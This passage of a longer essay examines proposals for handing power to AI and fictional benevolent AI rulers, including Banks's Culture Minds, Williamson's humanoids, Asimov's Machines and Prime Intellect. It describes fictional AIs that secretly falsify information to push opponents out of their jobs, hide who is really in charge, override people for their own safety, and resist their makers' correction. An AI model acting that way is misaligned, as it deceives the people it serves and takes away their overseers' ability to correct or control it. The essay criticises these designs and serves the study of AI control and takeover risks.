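According to Mowshowitz's summary, which he tries to put in a form Alexander would accept, Alexander thinks a global pause is the best plan and worth attempting, but probably won't happen. Alexander also thinks that a large share of the futures in which people survive don't include a pause. He therefore opposes campaigns that urge AI companies and their staff to stop unilaterally, since these could leave the careful developers weaker if the race continues. Mowshowitz disagrees, and thinks people who are building something that might kill everyone should stop.

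If Alexander is right about this, his five forms are less useful than they look, because they assume an AI that people have had time to examine. In the future he thinks more likely, several companies and countries are racing, each has months at most to check its system, and the people checking it will lose the race if they find a problem. "To our own satisfaction" would then mean to the satisfaction of a few executives or officials under great pressure.

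Teslo's complaint about consent is hard to answer. She finds it difficult to see what democracy would mean after a handover, or at what point most of humanity would agree to one. A pause would give people a chance to answer her, because the governments that had agreed to stop would have to agree to start again, and in the meantime their citizens could debate whether to do so. Even so, an agreement between a few governments would leave out many people, including some living under dictators.

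Teslo reports a conversation with someone who builds AI at one of the big laboratories. He told her that permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not the outcome he preferred, but that nobody could stop superintelligence now, that he saw no other option once it arrived, and that it was better than everyone dying. Alexander, by contrast, thinks a good AI ruler might be better than human ones. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that AI progress and its risks are painful to think about, and that this pain makes people receptive to ideologies in which AI's replacement of humanity is desirable, heroic or inevitable. The argument is about successionism rather than handover, but the appeal of inevitability fits the builder rather well. This doesn't show that he is wrong, because people can have a comforting reason for believing something true, but it is a reason to examine his claim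 that there is no other option more closely.

### Many AIs instead of one

Several critics reject the assumption that one system, or a few, will end up in charge. Parekh expects billions of AIs working for eight billion people. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, argues that concentrated power is the greatest risk. He wants several companies competing with closed models, open models alongside them, and a community that uses its AIs to check one another. He also points out that proposed safeguards against AI misuse can themselves lead to totalitarianism. This concern applies to Turchin's plan for a surveillance state run by an intelligence service.

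Alexander had anticipated part of this. He says the military would still have to take orders from someone, even if everyone owned an AI and the economy's work were divided equally among them. If the president gives the orders, he can stage a coup whenever he likes. If the president, the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve each order, they can conspire to divide the future among themselves. Alexander also considers requiring 51% of voters to approve every military order with personal digital keys, but doubts that anyone would adopt this system. In a country with 170 million voters, about 87 million would have to approve an order to intercept a missile before it landed.

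His point is a good one, and the pluralists need to answer it. A partial answer is that a coup in one country would leave other countries' governments in place. An army whose machines came from several makers, with different training, would also be harder to turn all at once, because its soldiers would disagree more than copies would. But such an army is more a modification of the Kemalist AI than an alternative to it, since each machine would still have to be willing to refuse.

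Naam says he would reconsider if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. Alexander and most of the AI safety community do believe this, so much of the disagreement over whether to have one AI or many depends on the factual question of how dangerous a single system can become. If one rogue system could kill everyone, then in a world with billions of AI systems, either all of them must be safe or the safe ones must be able to stop the others every time.

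### What AI developers have said

Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes the character and values the company wants its AI to have. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic says it expects to let AIs act more independently as trust in them grows. It considers giving them high-stakes power that nobody could take back a much larger step that calls for extreme caution, and wants to avoid making such decisions now wherever possible. The constitution also asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct AI during the present period. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, stated in 2025 that humanity should control how people use AI and how its behaviour is shaped.

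These positions rule out the Night Watchman and God for now, because neither would be of much use if people could take its power back. They don't clearly rule out an AI president with a fixed term. Anthropic is already close to the Kemalist AI on one point, and for almost exactly Alexander's reasons. The constitution notes that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, and it asks Claude to refuse as those others might have.

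The Kemalist army would go beyond refusal and defend democracy, by force if necessary. Claude is supposed to decline to take part, and not to resist correction or shutdown by those properly in charge of it. This restraint makes Claude much less likely to overthrow a government for the government's own good, as the Turkish army did. It also offers less protection, because a usurper who controls the computers could switch off the AI that refused and train another that complied.

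Anthropic's critics suspect that the company intends more than its constitution admits. Zhou mentions a 2023 Anthropic slide that envisaged a "utopia ruled by God in a box", and Parekh notes that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown spoke in a 2025 interview of expecting a "handoff". The slide is old and its phrase is odd, since whoever controlled the box would be the real ruler, which may be more worrying than a handover. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* contains a different reply to the charge that Anthropic's plan is handoverism, which is that the company has no plan. Dario Amodei answered the accusations at length on Twitter in November 2026. By 3 December, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197* (2026), he had also published a second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with five things that AI legislation needs to include.

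OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from a Harvard lecture, describes how a developer can keep every promise in its constitution and still contribute to a handover that nobody decided on. A note at the top says the views are the author's own, not the company's, and Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, identifies the author as Dean Ball. Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts, allocate its capital and make its products, all better than people can, even with AI's help. Human managers would only slow the company down, so its owners have a strong incentive to hand control to the AI. If this happens throughout the economy, people lose their primacy through ordinary competition. Ball thinks they might benefit tremendously if the machines held them in high regard, or might matter less and less. He objects to the end of human primacy in either case, and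 says that the people who expect it mostly don't say so.

Ball's story is a more serious challenge to Alexander than the complaint that he ignores democracy. Alexander asks people to consider a handover openly, with a candidate they can examine and vote on. Ball's story has no candidate. Each company could bring back its human managers at any time, so no single step is irreversible, but the first to do so would lose its customers to the others. Mowshowitz concludes that if people cannot build such powerful AIs without handing power to them or doing something even worse, then perhaps they should not build them.

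## The Minds of Banks's Culture novels

In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, humanoid peoples have lived for thousands of years alongside benevolent superintelligent machines that run almost everything, and nearly all of these people like this arrangement. Banks, a Scottish novelist who died in 2013, published ten books in the series between 1987 and 2012. He explained how the fictional society works in *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994).

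Elon Musk, who named two SpaceX landing ships after vessels in the novels, has described himself as a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks described. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei compared the future he hopes for to the Culture. Banks was a socialist who distrusted markets. When Roberts (2014) asked him in an interview about critics who took it for an American libertarian ideal, he called the Culture "hippy commies with hyper-weapons".

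### How the Culture works

In Banks's chronology the Culture formed about nine thousand years ago, when ships and space habitats from seven or eight humanoid species allied to stay independent of the states and companies they had come from. It now has some thirty trillion citizens. Most live on Orbitals, rings about three million kilometres across that orbit a star, and each can hold perhaps fifty billion people. Energy and materials are practically unlimited, so people get what they ask for and nobody uses money. Machines too simple to be conscious do the dull work, and people work only when they enjoy it.

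The Culture has no laws. Someone who behaves badly stops getting invitations to parties and may find sarcastic anonymous articles about themselves on the network. A murderer gets an offer of treatment and a slap-drone, a small robot that follows them for the rest of their life to make sure they never kill again.

People can switch off pain, release mood-altering drugs from glands in their own heads, and change sex over about a year. They usually live for three and a half to four centuries and then die, which the Culture regards as natural. Death is optional, though, and some people choose biological immortality or go into storage until something interesting happens.

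Banks thought these freedoms would also show the society where it was going wrong. If one sex had better lives, more and more people would become that sex, and pressure for change would build. If most citizens spent their days drugged, everyone would know that something was wrong with reality. This is an ingenious supplement to elections, because the way people live shows what they think of their lives. But it works only if whoever reads the signals wants to improve people's lives, since a worse ruler could change the people instead.

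Machines called Minds are in charge of the Culture. A Mind runs each starship, and one usually runs each Orbital from a Hub at its centre. People on the ships have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites", because they aren't needed to operate anything. In *The Culture of 'The Culture'*, a doctoral thesis on the series, Norman argues that the Minds amount to a state that provides health care, defence and total surveillance, and that people overlook this state because it is built into their surroundings.

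Any citizen can propose a ballot on any issue, and everyone the issue affects, human or machine, has one vote. The Hub usually carries out the result. There is less to vote on aboard a ship, though even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when their guests suggest a detour to see a supernova.

Norman gives an example from *Look to Windward* (2000), in which Bregan Latrey wants to build cable cars across a wilderness on the Orbital of Masaq'. The Hub Mind thinks the place should stay wild and won't build them, but it gives him the manufacturing capacity to do it himself. Opponents who call themselves the Preservationeers start undoing his work. After many votes, including votes on who may vote, Latrey gets his cable cars on condition that he never does the same anywhere else. The Mind gave way despite its opinion, which is more than many human planners would do, but not much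 depended on the outcome.

In the Culture, the climber from the first test situation could make her climb. In *Consider Phlebas* (1987), a young woman named Fal 'Ngeestra falls while mountaineering and lies in pain for a day. Most citizens carry a terminal, a device that connects them to the nearest Mind, so rescue normally comes quickly. A climber who wanted a 1 in 50 chance of dying would probably have to leave her terminal at home.

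It is less clear whether an Orbital's residents could vote to switch off their caretaker. At the end of *Look to Windward* the Hub Mind destroys itself after arranging for a successor, so an Orbital can evidently replace its Mind. But the Hub itself would have to carry out a vote to have no Mind at all, and Banks's rule that Hubs *usually* implement what people decide doesn't settle whether it would.

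### Why the Minds keep humans

Since nobody needs humans to run anything, their survival depends on what the Minds want. Fetlińska (2018), in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series*, finds Banks's explanation of the Minds' motives in *Look to Windward*. Anyone who builds a mind that may outgrow their own has good reason not to build one that loathes them, and the Culture's AIs keep something of the character of the species that first made them. Some civilisations tried to make "perfect" AIs with none of their makers' values, but those AIs almost immediately Sublimed, leaving the material universe.

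On this account, a machine with no bias toward anyone has no reason to look after people, or even to stay. This conflicts with the idea, which Goertzel would like to believe, that a superintelligence will become compassionate as it develops. The novels also contain many superintelligences outside the Culture that don't share its values.

The Minds are also fond of people. In *Excession* (1996), a ship says it became fascinated by its passengers, and that ships gossip about whose careers flourished and whose love affairs ended badly. Another ship, the *Sleeper Service*, blames itself for a couple's separation and goes to great lengths to reunite them forty years later. Some Minds say they would die to protect the humans in their care. One drone, however, says it could never stand humans, "the squidgy great slow lumps".

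A reader who replied to *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky's post about the Culture, proposed a colder explanation. A country that is worse at producing everything can still be worth trading with, so Minds might keep humans for what they make. Another reader replied that this fails if resources limit production. If one unit of resources lets a Mind make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets, and lets a human make one of either, the Mind should make everything, and the matter in the human would be more useful as part of another Mind. I think the second reader is right, which leaves only affection to protect the humans.

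This is close to what Hinton wants, although Banks's Minds behave more like hosts than mothers. According to Banks's essay, a small number of AIs turn out badly, and the Culture offers them cooperative redesign, a more limited role or exile. In *Excession*, Minds that go far enough astray risk being destroyed by the others. The Culture relies on its many good Minds to deal with the occasional bad one, so it hasn't solved alignment, and somebody building the first superintelligence would have no such Minds to help.

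### The blackmail of Gurgeh

Jernau Gurgeh, the hero of *The Player of Games* (1988), is one of the Culture's best game-players, and he is bored. Special Circumstances, the branch that does the Culture's spying and dirty work, wants to send him to the Empire of Azad, where a very complicated game determines who holds power. A drone called Mawhrin-Skel, supposedly a reject from Special Circumstances, draws him into cheating against a talented girl, then threatens to expose him unless he takes the mission and gets the drone reinstated. He accepts, and his playing helps to bring down the empire.

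The reader learns only at the end that the narrator is Mawhrin-Skel, which accompanied Gurgeh throughout the mission disguised as a different drone and was working for Special Circumstances all along. Norman points out that a narrator this dishonest allows another reading, in which the drone really was a reject and used the affair to get its job back. On either reading, Special Circumstances had hidden the empire from most citizens and gave Gurgeh the details a little at a time.

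If the first reading is right, the Culture trapped one of its own citizens into risking his life. Its purpose was to change Azad, so this wasn't paternalism, though it did cure his boredom. Gurgeh was living quietly at home when Special Circumstances chose him, and he had no way to find out what had been done to him, let alone complain. This weakens one possible defence of the Culture, that Special Circumstances is a tiny part of it and most people never meet it.

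The same machines have one strict scruple, against reading people's minds. Fetlińska explains that thought and memory are practically the only private property the Culture recognises, and that even thinking about doing so is the worst of bad manners. In *Excession* a ship called the *Grey Area* reads minds anyway, mainly those of people guilty of atrocities, but the other ships shun it and have given it an obscene nickname.

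The Minds' rule against reading people's minds is valuable because a caretaker that read everyone's mind could head off opposition before anyone voiced it. But the rule protects people less than it seems to, because the Minds can watch every part of their habitats and are very good at working out what someone is thinking. They could guess that Gurgeh, a proud man, might cheat without reading his mind. Humans also have no part in enforcing the rule, which depends on the Minds' disapproval of one another.

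### Ziller's symphony

Ziller, a Chelgrian composer in *Look to Windward*, lives on Masaq' in exile from his species. He asks the Hub Mind whether it could write a symphony that he would take for one of his own. It could, so he asks what the point is of writing anything himself. The Mind compares him to a climber who struggles for days up a mountain and finds people picnicking on the summit who came by aircraft. The climber could also have flown if he had only wanted the view.

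Banks gave Roberts much the same answer. People in the Culture make art because they enjoy it and find it fulfilling, not to prove how brilliant they are, because they know that "almost any Mind could do it better".

The crowds who want to hear Ziller's new piece give the Mind's position some support. Alan Jacobs's "The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks," in *The New Atlantis*, describes how anybody on the Orbital could experience the concert through a perfect simulation. But people want real seats so badly that they invite people they dislike to dinner, and even agree to go camping, in exchange for tickets, in effect reinventing money. They care about how an experience comes about as well as what it is like, which is also why a human symphony might be worth having when a machine could produce an equal one.

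This works for someone who loves composing. It is less help to someone who wanted to be of use.

### Horza's case and the urge to be useful

In *Consider Phlebas*, the first Culture novel, Banks gave the case against the Culture to the hero, Bora Horza Gobuchul. Horza fights for the Idirans, religious conquerors whose faith he doesn't share. He tells a Culture agent that the Idirans, however many people they kill, are at least on the side of ordinary biological life. He says the people of the Culture are ruled by their machines and have reached an evolutionary dead end into which they want to drag everybody else.

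Banks told Roberts that he had tried very hard to present this side, but admitted that he sympathized with the Culture. Horza chooses terrible allies in the Idirans, and the war destroys 53 planets. But Horza's complaint about who is in charge doesn't depend on that alliance. Banks partly concedes the complaint in the same book, where he writes that the one desire the Culture cannot satisfy from within is "the urge not to feel useless".

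The Culture satisfies that urge through Contact, which includes Special Circumstances and tries to improve less advanced civilisations, often without asking them. Jacobs thinks the citizens' contentment depends on this interference, and concludes that "Utopia requires enemies". Before the events of *Look to Windward*, Contact secretly promoted an egalitarian movement among the Chelgrians, who had a rigid caste system, and caused a civil war that killed billions. Jacobs suspects that the Minds can manage people who speak the Culture's language and use its drugs, but are much worse at predicting anyone else.

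When Roberts raised the Chelgrian war, Banks replied that nobody gets it right every time. The Culture admits its mistake and adds the failure to the statistics that guide later interventions, which makes them less risky. This is a reasonable way to learn, but it doesn't help the people who died. If Jacobs is right, the Minds have a good record at home because they govern people who grew up among Minds. A new caretaker on Earth would begin with eight billion people who hadn't, so its position would be more like Contact's among the Chelgrians.

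Banks brought the Culture to Earth once, in the novella *The State of the Art*. A Contact ship studies Earth in 1977, and one of its crew argues that the Culture should step in to stop humanity from ruining the planet. The Culture decides to leave Earth alone, as a comparison for the worlds where it does intervene.

### Whether the Minds take over the story

Yudkowsky calls Banks "the one to beat" among writers of science-fictional utopias. In *Amputation of Destiny*, part of his Fun Theory series on what would make a future worth living in, Yudkowsky argues that the Culture's main problem is the existence of the Minds.

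Yudkowsky compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories. Aslan defeats the White Witch, and he could have led the armies without the four children who supposedly defeat her. The people of the Culture are similarly unnecessary, even to Contact's good works, which a Mind could do better and faster. Yudkowsky sees a mismatch here, because the Minds don't need the humans and "the humans need to be needed". He also thinks that relieving suffering cannot give life a lasting purpose, since the rescuers may one day run out of people to rescue.

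As a remedy, he suggests that designers could either keep superintelligences off the humans' playing field or create people whose emotional makeup doesn't leave them feeling overshadowed. He would like existing people to grow gradually into Minds themselves, and he finds it telling that the Culture's citizens don't seem to get any smarter in four hundred years. He also refuses to create a sentient superintelligence on his own authority, because doing so might decide for everyone that humanity has given way to a successor. He thinks the first superintelligence should, if possible, have no inner experience, and that humanity could decide later whether to create Minds.

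This leaves Yudkowsky in an odd position. He wants to remove the Minds' character, but coherent extrapolated volition would give a machine at least as much power as they have. An impersonal system that only set background rules might be as easy to live with as the weather, which nobody feels upstaged by. But a system that weighed people's wishes and overrode some of them would be much less like the weather. Horza's objection that a machine was in charge would still apply, even if Ziller no longer had a rival composer.

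Gradual growth also has a problem. One reader pointed out that, among six billion people, somebody will want to become a Mind immediately, and the first to do so will overshadow everybody else. Preventing this would mean limiting one person's intelligence because the others aren't ready.

Another reply is that most people were never main characters. A farmer in 1300 had no more influence on the course of history than a citizen of the Culture has, and most people alive now have hardly any more. Gurgeh complains before his mission that "the individual is obsolete", and adds that this is why everyone is safe and comfortable. Norman thinks the loss of individuality in this sense defines Banks's utopia.

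The reply is convincing about fame and power but not about being needed. Without the farmer, his children would have gone hungry. In the Culture, friends and families can still matter enormously to one another, but nobody depends on another person for food, medicine or safety. Fal 'Ngeestra, the injured climber, is an exception because she is a Referrer, one of the very few people among the Culture's thirty trillion whose judgement is good enough for the Minds to consult.

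### Whether the citizens were made to like it

Boris the Brave, in *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* (2025), deliberately reads the series against its author's intentions. He discounts what citizens say about the Culture and relies only on what happens. The Culture has thousands of times as many people as Earth, but nearly all of them share the same values, and it has to recruit an outsider when it needs somebody ruthless. Nobody uses the free resources to raise an army of indoctrinated clones, so he infers that something stops them. He concludes that the Minds control the population, probably through its genes, to keep it content. He also thinks the values of the founding Minds are locked in, and that humans are "closer to pets than independent agents".

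He overstates some of this. He says that anything remotely interesting happens outside the Culture, but much of *Look to Windward* takes place on a Culture Orbital, and one of his readers cites the cable cars as evidence of real disagreement. The clone armies may be missing only because Banks didn't write about them, but Boris rules out that explanation by treating the books as reports from a real place.

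The charge of manipulation is much stronger, and Banks gave evidence for it. He told Roberts that people would probably have to change their genes to have any chance of living in a utopia. The Culture's language, Marain, was meant to be free of cultural bias but also to encourage people to think clearly and humanely, and he conceded that this second aim made it "not really culturally neutral at all". Jacobs notes that the Minds designed Marain, and that a drone sees Gurgeh's personality change when he spends his days speaking the language of Azad.

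So the Culture shapes the people who do the choosing before they are old enough to object. It matters who decided on this shaping. Banks describes long eras in which people altered themselves or their children as a matter of fashion. If human parents chose these traits over thousands of years, the shaping would be more like an upbringing than a form of control. But the Minds were present for most of that time, and nothing in the books would let a citizen tell which choices were the parents' own.

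### Leaving, and who restrains the Minds

Defenders of the Culture can reply that unhappy citizens are free to leave. Someone who renounces the Culture loses access to its technology, and Contact supervises their arrival elsewhere so that they don't begin with too great an advantage over the locals. In *The State of the Art*, a Contact crew member named Linter decides to stay on Earth and live as an ordinary human. The ship lets him, and he dies in a violent attack.

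Whole communities leave too. When the ships and habitats voted on whether to fight the Idirans, the minority declared itself neutral and split off as the Peace faction. Few real states would let a dissenting province leave during a war. Much of the faction never rejoined, and Banks estimates the remaining faction at millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals.

This is a strong reply to Boris, but it has two limits. The Peace faction took its Minds with it, whereas an individual who wants to live without Minds has to give up the Culture's technology as well. Leaving also requires somewhere to go. The galaxy of the novels has a few dozen major spacefaring civilisations, so the Culture is not a singleton in Bostrom's sense. People under a caretaker that ruled the whole of Earth would have nowhere to go unless it deliberately left some territory outside its power.

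The Minds also restrain one another, as their treatment of the *Grey Area* suggests. In a harder case from *Excession*, a group of Minds secretly lures the Affront, a species notorious for its cruelty, into stealing Culture warships, which would give the Culture a pretext for a war to tame the species. Other Minds grow suspicious and investigate, but the human characters know almost nothing about this. Such checks resemble those that medieval barons placed on a king, which sometimes helped the peasants but gave them no say.

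One reader of *Amputation of Destiny* thinks people should accept that bargain because human societies have always fallen to people hungry for power and need something like the Minds to stop them. Alexander later made a similar case for an AI army. Protection from the power-hungry is the best reason the novels suggest for putting up with the Minds, but the argument works only if the Minds are as decent as Banks says.

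### What a novel can show about a design

Banks could make the Minds decent simply by writing them that way. Another reader of Yudkowsky's post observed that Banks had only a human brain with which to imagine superintelligences, so the Minds talk and scheme like very clever people. The Minds' need for human agents such as Gurgeh is also doubtful. Fetlińska suggests that humans may be in *Excession* partly because readers would feel too estranged without them, and Boris thinks an artificial agent would do the work of Special Circumstances better. The novels' examples of useful humans therefore reflect the needs of a story more than those of a superintelligence.

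The novels also begin after the hardest part, the Culture's formation. Banks says this was "a lot less easy and more troubled" than the Culture's later manner suggests, and that the story is too complicated to tell in the essay. Anyone who wanted to build something similar would need that story most. Banks told Roberts that humans may be too stupid and aggressive ever to become like the Culture.

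The Culture novels are useful for finding out what people would object to in a caretaker that worked. Yudkowsky, Jacobs and Boris can all grant that the Minds are enormously capable and that life in the Culture is comfortable, yet they object to different things. Yudkowsky wouldn't want to be overshadowed by the Minds even if they never meddled, Jacobs worries about what they do to outsiders, and Boris doubts that the citizens' contentment is their own. Proving that a caretaker was perfectly aligned with its makers' intentions would not answer any of these objections.

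## Stories in which a well-meaning machine does harm

In three other well-known stories, a well-meaning machine follows its instructions with disturbing results. The robots in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) put people's safety above everything else. In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the Machines that run the world economy secretly steer the people in it. The computer in Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* (written in 1994) abolishes death and want and leaves people with nothing at stake. The writers chose these outcomes, so the stories are not evidence that real machines would behave this way. But readers can check whether each step follows from the instructions, and most do.

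### Williamson's humanoids

"With Folded Hands" first appeared in Astounding Science Fiction (1947). Its hero, Underhill, sells clumsy household androids in a small town. He finds a new shop run entirely by small, black, graceful robots called humanoids. Their motto, which they call the Prime Directive, is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". A single brain on a distant planet controls all of them.

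The motto leaves open what a humanoid should do when obeying a person would expose somebody to harm. The humanoids put guarding first, and nearly everything people do carries some risk. They consider driving too dangerous for human beings, so every car will have a humanoid driver. Running a business is hard and worrying, and humanoids can do it better, so Underhill must sign his over to them. When he says he would rather support his family and take care of himself, a humanoid answers that the Prime Directive makes this impossible. It also tells him that nobody will need a police force once every human being is "completely supervised".

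Most readers would object by the time the humanoids take Underhill's business. But Williamson is fair to the humanoids about the driving, since Underhill has just run a stop light in a temper and could have killed someone.

Underhill's objections don't help, partly because the humanoids hardly ever need force. They deposit so much money at the local bank that it stops lending to him. They put a humanoid in every home on a free trial, which they expect will make most people glad to sign. One of his own salesmen takes a humanoid, hears that he no longer has to work, and resigns.

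Underhill's lodger, Sledge, is an old man who built the humanoids and has been running from them for nearly fifty years. He resists more seriously, by trying to destroy the brain that controls them. He fails, and they operate on him. Afterwards, according to Writing Atlas' *With Folded Hands*, they explain that a brain tumour had made him believe he was their creator. The humanoids count unhappiness as a harm, so they treat a protest as a symptom. Underhill sees what has happened to Sledge and assures them that he himself is "perfectly happy". Both men now appear content, so the humanoids see no sign that anything is wrong.

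According to Galaxy Press, Williamson explained the story by saying that things people build with the best intentions can have disastrous consequences. He also traced its emotional force to his childhood on an isolated frontier, where adults who loved him protected him too much. Hinton wants machines that care for people as a mother does, which is the kind of care Williamson remembered having too much of. Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, an appreciation for the Libertarian Futurist Society, treats the story as an example of science-fiction writers commenting on one another's work. The most obvious candidates for the work Williamson was commenting on are Asimov's robot stories of the 1940s.

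Williamson expanded the story into a novel, *The Humanoids*, in which the machines give unhappy people a drug that makes them content. Kirkus Reviews calls the novel more hopeful than the story. Its hero comes to accept the humanoids, but only after his mind is altered, so readers can reasonably doubt how hopeful this is.

Several of the real proposals include safeguards against ranking safety above all else. CEV is meant to account for every human value, including liberty. Yudkowsky's Sysop and Alexander's Night Watchman use a simpler safeguard, protecting people only from one another. Either would let Underhill keep his business and let the climber go up her mountain, whereas the humanoids would stop her.

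This guard is weaker than it looks, because most activities put other people at some small risk. Suppose a human driver has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing someone else, and a machine driver has almost none. A watchman told to prevent harm to others then has a reason to stop everyone from driving. It needs a threshold for how much risk one person may impose on another, and the guard's value depends on where its designers set it.

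The Nanny's inhibition against actions that most people would oppose if they foresaw the results might have worked in Underhill's town at first. His neighbours liked the free trial, but they would probably have refused it if they had foreseen what happened to Sledge. The inhibition would have worked less well later, when the humanoids could alter anyone who regretted signing.

### Asimov's Machines

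Asimov first stated his Three Laws of Robotics explicitly in *Runaround* (1942), a story about a robot stuck between two of them. Under the Laws, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with that law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the others. The editors of the ML Anthology, an archive of machine-learning papers that includes the story, say that the Laws have influenced discussions of AI safety and alignment.

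"The Evitable Conflict" takes place in 2052, when the Machines have ended shortages, waste, famine and unemployment, as Deseret News (2026) recounts. Stephen Byerley, the World Coordinator, notices small errors that such capable computers shouldn't make. According to LitCharts' *I, Robot*, a canal in Mexico is two months behind schedule, the mercury mines at Almaden are producing too little, and a hydroponics plant is laying people off. Byerley finds links between these cases and the Society for Humanity, a group opposed to the Machines. He suspects it of tampering, according to COVE's *Isaac Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict"*.

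In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict", Susan Calvin, an expert on robot minds, tells the World Co-ordinator, Stephen Byerley, that the Machines running the world's economy made their recent errors on purpose. Because the Machines serve everyone at once, their version of the First Law is that no Machine may harm humanity or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm. They infer that humanity would suffer if it lost them, so they must protect themselves. The Society for Humanity threatens them, so they give its members slightly wrong information, enough to move them out of influential jobs without seriously harming anyone. They also conclude that people would be unhappy to learn who was really in charge, so they don't tell them.

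Two changes make this possible. First, the Machines protect humanity rather than each human being, so they can trade one person's career against the general good. A robot under the original First Law would have trouble justifying the loss of a single innocent manager's job. Second, the Machines judge for themselves whether the world could do without them, which is the same conflict of interest as in the vote to switch a caretaker off. I don't think that vote would ever take place under Asimov's Machines, because the people likely to organise it would have lost their positions years earlier. The climber would probably be free to go, since her death would not harm humanity as a whole.

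A person can't object to interference that he doesn't know about. An engineer who loses his post over a late canal will blame himself or his suppliers. People can't escape the Machines' control by ignoring their advice, because the Machines use each departure as data for the next problem. If a manager always orders 10% less steel than the Machine recommends, it can recommend 111 tons to get an order of about 100. When Byerley asks the Machines about the errors, they reply only that the matter admits of no explanation.

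Byerley is horrified when he learns the truth, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful, because the Machines have made war and economic conflict avoidable for good. EBSCO notes that they have also made themselves indispensable. The reader never finds out for certain whether Byerley, the one official in a position to complain, is a human or a robot.

Asimov seems to have sided largely with Calvin. Googe (2017) argues in a master's thesis that Asimov kept his faith in technology after the horrors of the Second World War, and still saw it as a way to help humanity and even prevent conflict. Williamson wrote his story soon after the war and came to nearly the opposite view.

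The Machines do much less harm than the humanoids, and some readers will accept Calvin's bargain. But people who don't know about a bargain cannot refuse or renegotiate it. CEV doesn't protect against this. Yudkowsky thought that an AI would harm people by displaying its reasoning, much as the Machines expected the truth to harm them. The paper *Position* offers the best protection because it makes honesty one of the minimum standards that no extrapolated wish may override. Alexander's imaginary Claude 10 also protects against this, since it cannot lie.

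An honesty rule would have stopped the false figures, but the Machines could still have steered the engineer out of his job with true statements, such as accurate praise of a rival. They could also have declined to explain themselves without breaking the rule. A safeguard therefore also needs to make the machine disclose what it is trying to achieve and give people some way to check. Byerley discovers the steering only because he has production figures that don't add up and an expert who understands how the Machines think, and a government that relied on its caretaker for both would have no independent source of either.

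### Prime Intellect

In Williams's novel, a computer scientist named Lawrence builds Prime Intellect, an AI that obeys Asimov's Three Laws. Its chips rely on a new physical effect, and it works out how to use this effect to move and remake matter at any distance. Out of curiosity, it then scans the largest building in the area, which turns out to be a hospital.

Caroline Hubert, who is 106 and has cancer in every organ, is dying from an accidental overdose of morphine. Prime Intellect may not let her die through inaction, so it starts her heart and removes the morphine molecule by molecule. This brings back her pain, which it doesn't notice. It removes the tumours, but she is still frail and it doesn't know why. It needs more computing power to find out, so it copies its circuits into spare silicon crystals. It then reads a medical encyclopaedia and learns that Caroline is simply old, and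 that everyone else on the planet will die in the same way unless something prevents this. Lawrence's mistake, Williams writes, is that he "had not realized how much harm his super-intelligent creation could perceive."

Few people would object to what Prime Intellect does at the bedside. But by that evening it has also replaced every radioactive atom on Earth with a safe one to get rid of nuclear weapons. It later moves humanity into a simulated world where nobody stays dead and everybody can have whatever they ask for.

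Lawrence has a chance to object much earlier. After a gunman attacks a television show, Prime Intellect refuses Lawrence's direct order to let him appear live again. He could edit out the association that caused the refusal, but he is too proud of the machine's independence. On the day of the overdose he tries to add three rules, against altering people, reading their minds or changing their surroundings without permission. Prime Intellect accepts the first two but rejects the last because it is busy saving Caroline. Lawrence could still try cutting the power, but he can't bring himself to do it. Soon he can no longer edit its mind, although he can still inspect it.

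Nearly six hundred years later in Williams's story, some people use their freedom to suffer and die. These thrill-seekers, called Death Jockeys, sign contracts that make Prime Intellect stand back until they are dead, after which it revives them. Other people have found the pleasure centres in their own brains and have Prime Intellect stimulate them. Lawrence's rule against reading minds stops it from looking for those centres, but it has to obey anyone who tells it to stimulate a particular neuron. Some of these people never do anything else again. The climber could make her climb in this world, but it could no longer kill her for good, so it would not be the climb she wanted.

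Caroline, now young and healthy, has become a Death Jockey. She believes that people need something to fight, resist or work for in order to be human. She travels to see Lawrence and blame him, but discovers that he cannot change anything either.

Caroline can argue with Prime Intellect, but it recognises only arguments about harm. For any action, it divides the harm of acting by the harm of not acting, and it must act when the result falls below 1. For undoing its transformation of the world, the figure is 4.6. Caroline says that the pleasure-seekers are as good as dead, that nobody ever returns from that state, and that in an endless life everyone will eventually fall into it. The figure drops to 1.12, and to 1.002 when Lawrence agrees with her. When he then asks Prime Intellect to stimulate his pleasure centre, the figure reaches 0.999 and the system breaks down, though Caroline has never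 persuaded it that people are entitled to refuse its care.

Her argument is better than it may sound. If each person had a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling into the trap in any year, and nobody ever got out, more than 99.99% of people would be in it after 100,000 years. But it is an argument against only one dangerous pleasure. A machine could refuse that request and still provide everything else, and Caroline would be just as angry. The machine seems to give little weight to her complaint that nothing matters any more unless she can turn it into a count of deaths.

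Williams, who had counted cards in casinos, explains that complaint in a later essay, *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*. He had sat with players so skilled that they were bored while winning or losing tens of thousands of dollars an hour. He thinks happiness depends on accomplishing something, so more power doesn't make people happier.

He also reports that, according to theorists of safe superintelligence, the Three Laws fail because they deal with people's immediate desires and give the machine no higher goals or ethical system for interpreting them. Williams himself says Lawrence's real failure was to build an AI that prevents its maker from fixing it.

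After the breakdown, Caroline and Lawrence find themselves in an empty world where they must work to survive, and they value each day again. Williams suggests that Prime Intellect may have staged this world because it had learned that what people ask for isn't always what they need. If so, Caroline has not won, because Prime Intellect has secretly steered her into a life with stakes, as Asimov's Machines would have done.

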